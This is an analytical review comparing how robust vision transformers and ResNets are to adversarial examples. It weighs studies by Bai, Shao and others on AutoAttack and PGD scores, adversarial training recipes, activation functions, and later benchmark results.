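At a radius of 0.001, AutoAttack left DeiT-S with 22.1% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 with 17.8%. At 4/255, both scored 0%. Bai and colleagues used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so the 4.3-point gap has a standard error of only about a quarter of a point. The difference between these two networks is therefore real, although nobody knows how much it would vary if the team retrained them.

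The gap is much smaller than in two other AutoAttack tests at the same radius:

| Study | DeiT-S | 50-layer ResNet | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 22.1% | 17.8% | 4.3 |
| Shao and colleagues | 30.2% | 13.2% | 17.0 |
| Fu and colleagues | 51.9% | 25.4% | 26.5 |

A difference in model size cannot explain why the gap fell from 17.0 to 4.3 points, because Shao and colleagues' DeiT-S and ResNet50-32x4d were already about equal in size. Sampling error cannot explain it either, since the standard error of their gap, measured on 1,000 images, is about 1.8 points.

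The checkpoints are a more likely cause. Shao and colleagues used published DeiT-S weights, which were trained with the longer recipe, and their ResNet was probably a ResNeXt. About two thirds of the drop in the transformer's lead comes from its lower score and one third from the ResNet's higher score. Longer training with more augmentation may therefore make DeiT-S more robust. The attack runs may also have differed, since Fu and colleagues reported a much higher score for DeiT-S.

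The transformer's remaining advantage is small when roughly converted to radius. If the score of Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S falls beyond 0.001 as steeply as Shao and colleagues' did, it would reach the ResNet's 17.8% at a radius between 0.0011 and 0.0013, depending on the method of interpolation. The transformer would therefore withstand changes 10% to 30% larger than the ResNet could. The same calculation for Shao and colleagues' pair gives changes 1.5 to 2.2 times as large.

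The training recipe could account for the last 4.3 points. Bai and colleagues could have checked this, because they trained a ResNet-50 with AdamW, the cosine schedule and all three augmentations for a separate test on unusual images. It reached 76.3% clean accuracy, but they did not report its score under AutoAttack. They therefore report no AutoAttack result on undefended models that directly supports their claim that convolutional networks become equally robust with a transformer's recipe.

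### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Both undefended models scored zero at 4/255, so Bai and colleagues turned to adversarial training, which raises scores enough to compare architectures at a standard radius. This comparison measures how robust adversarial training can make an architecture, and an architecture could lead on that without being more robust when undefended, or the reverse. But if self-attention were inherently harder to fool, one would expect at least some of its advantage to remain after adversarial training.

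To save computing time, the team made each training example with a single PGD step at 4/255. ResNet-50 trained normally, but DeiT-S had only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Bai and colleagues blamed the combination of strong augmentation and adversarial changes, which made the images too hard to learn from. They fixed this by gradually strengthening the augmentation over the first ten epochs, which raised DeiT-S's accuracy to about 44%.

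| Model | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The standard ResNet-50 trailed the transformer by 9.1 points under AutoAttack, and changing its activation function removed the whole gap. An activation function is the simple nonlinear step that a network applies to each number between its linear layers. ResNets normally use ReLU and transformers use GELU:

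$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad \text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two functions are nearly equal for large positive or negative inputs. At zero, however, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of GELU changes smoothly. Adversarial training relies on gradients both to create the adversarial images and to update the weights, and sudden jumps make a gradient a poorer guide to what happens a short distance away. Earlier work had already found that smooth activation functions improve adversarial training.

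The activation function is part of the network itself, so Bai and colleagues speak loosely when they present this as a convolutional network adopting a transformer's training recipe. The parts of the recipe that do concern training harmed the adversarial training of ResNet-50, which collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with the three strong augmentations.

The result is still good evidence against a special role for self-attention, because a ResNet with GELU doesn't use it. It also shows that comparing whole architectures can easily mislead. A researcher who tested only the standard versions would have found a 9-point advantage for the transformer and might well have attributed it to attention.

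### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Shao and colleagues had also tested adversarial training and found no advantage for transformers. They adapted a pretrained ViT-B/16 to CIFAR-10's 32×32-pixel images by shrinking its patches to 4×4 pixels, and called the result ViT-B/4. They compared it with two convolutional networks, a small 18-layer ResNet and WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. They used a radius of 8/255 for both training and testing.

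They trained every model in two ways. One was ordinary adversarial training with seven-step PGD. The other was TRADES, which minimizes

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \beta\, \text{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{\text{adv}})\right).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the original image, and the second penalizes the model when its predictions for the original and attacked images differ. The constant β sets the balance between the two.

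| Model | Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet | PGD | 77.3% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| 18-layer ResNet | TRADES | 77.6% | 49.4% | 44.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD | 80.3% | 52.2% | 48.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 81.6% | 53.4% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/4 | PGD | 85.9% | 51.7% | 47.6% |
| ViT-B/4 | TRADES | 85.0% | 53.9% | 49.2% |

Under AutoAttack, ViT-B/4 trails WideResNet-34-10 by 0.8 points with PGD training and by 0.1 with TRADES, effectively a tie. The transformer's clean accuracy is 3 to 6 points higher, but it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and Shao and colleagues mention no such pretraining for the convolutional networks.

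The test may understate what the transformer can do. Shao and colleagues trained for only 20 epochs to limit computation, and they used SGD for all the models. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-S on ImageNet with a ResNet's optimizer and light augmentation, the model's accuracy under 100-step PGD was 8.4 points lower than with DeiT-S's own recipe. Shao and colleagues suggested that ViT might need more data or longer training. They called the experiment preliminary and acknowledged that ViT did not improve on the robust accuracy of large convolutional networks.

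Mahmood and colleagues, who used a different form of adversarial training, had found that a ResNet far outperformed three ViTs on the same dataset. Across the three studies, the transformer outperforms the ResNet only when the ResNet is small or uses ReLU.

Transformers were also harder to train adversarially. Shao and colleagues tried a fast method based on FGSM, and their ViT ended up with almost no accuracy under PGD. *In Transformer We Trust?* concludes that transformers are more fragile during adversarial training. But Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 also collapsed when they trained it with a transformer's optimizer, so part of this fragility comes from using a recipe designed for another architecture.

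### Patches and unusual images

Bai and colleagues also tested both models with an attack that places up to four textured patches on an image. Accuracy fell to 47.7% for DeiT-S and 19.7% for ResNet-50. Training the ResNet with CutMix and RandAug raised its accuracy under the attack to 52.4%, so augmentation can account for the transformer's lead.

DeiT-S did better than the ResNets, however, on images that nobody had altered to fool a model. It scored 12.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNets tend to misclassify, compared with 3.2% for the standard ResNet-50 and 6.3% for the best version the team could train. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images, DeiT-S had a mean corruption error of 48.0, compared with 57.9 for the standard ResNet and 52.3 for the best one. Training a ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S did not close the gap.

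These results make the adversarial findings more credible because they show that the method does not erase every difference between the two families. With the same pair of architectures and the same adjustments to the ResNet's training, the transformer still had a clear advantage on corrupted and unusual images.

### One shared recipe, or each model at its best?

In the 2022 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues replied that a shared training recipe can favor one architecture over the other. They argued that a fair test should compare each model at its best.

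Bai and colleagues' own experiments support the first part of this reply. The figures below are for adversarially trained models under 100-step PGD:

| Comparison | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both with a ResNet's recipe | 31.9% | 32.3% |
| Each with its own recipe | 40.3% | 32.3% |
| Each with its own recipe, both with GELU | 40.3% | 40.3% |

The two networks tie when both are trained with the ResNet's recipe, but only because that recipe suits the transformer badly. It also lowered DeiT-S's clean accuracy by 6.6 points. No recipe in the study worked well for both architectures, so training both with the same one would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

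The reply is weaker against the main results, because Bai and colleagues did let each architecture keep its own optimizer and augmentation. It applies best to the 100-epoch schedule, which left DeiT-S further below its potential than ResNet-50. The team also trained models for 300 epochs but reported only their results on natural images. AutoAttack scores for those models would have shown whether this gap matters.

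Comparing models at their best also has problems, because the training settings that give the highest clean accuracy may not give the highest robustness. For example, Shao and colleagues' ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimization was less accurate than DeiT-B on clean images but far more robust. Their convolutional networks were not at their best, since most were trained with older recipes that used little augmentation.

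The right comparison also depends on the claim. Someone choosing a model to deploy wants to know how good each one can get, so Shao and colleagues are right for that purpose. But they had attributed the robustness of transformers to the architecture. Comparing the best versions cannot support that claim, because the models may differ in optimizer, augmentation and activation function. Testing it requires controlled changes to one component at a time, such as Bai and colleagues' replacement of ReLU.

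The later study *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) came closer to the comparison that Shao and colleagues wanted. It adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained models on six small datasets and tuned the training settings separately for each. The models fell into three size groups between 5M and 90M parameters. A convolutional network ranked first on all six datasets, and a ConvNeXt with about 90M parameters had the best overall result. The ranking combines clean accuracy, common corruptions and three kinds of AutoAttack, so it does not show how the models compare on the $\ell_\infty$ attacks discussed here alone. The study also notes that attention-based models may do better at larger sizes.

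### The two families in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still cite both sides. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that vision transformers are generally more robust than convolutional networks, citing Shao and colleagues. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites Bai and colleagues for the view that transformers are not inherently more robust.

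A transformer holds the ImageNet record on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. A Swin-L modified with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the model's internal features, leads with 62.12% at 4/255, and none of the 30 models listed is newer than 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). According to RobustBench, an adapted attack lowered the score of a MeanSparse model on CIFAR-10 from 75.28% to 73.10%, so the ImageNet record may also be slightly too high.

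Ordinary adversarially trained transformers and convolutional networks are similarly robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives AutoAttack scores of 62.3% for Swin-L, a transformer, and 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, each with about 197M parameters. The difference is 22 images out of 1,000.

The same study also compares two models that are closer in clean accuracy, a small ViT with 22.8M parameters and a small ConvNeXt with 28.6M. Both classify 73.4% of clean images correctly. Under AutoAttack, the ViT classifies 49.5% correctly and the ConvNeXt 50.1%. Both models use a design from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), which replaces the layer that cuts the image into patches with a few convolutions. This change made adversarially trained models more robust,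 whereas Shao and colleagues had found that adding convolutions to an undefended transformer made it less robust.
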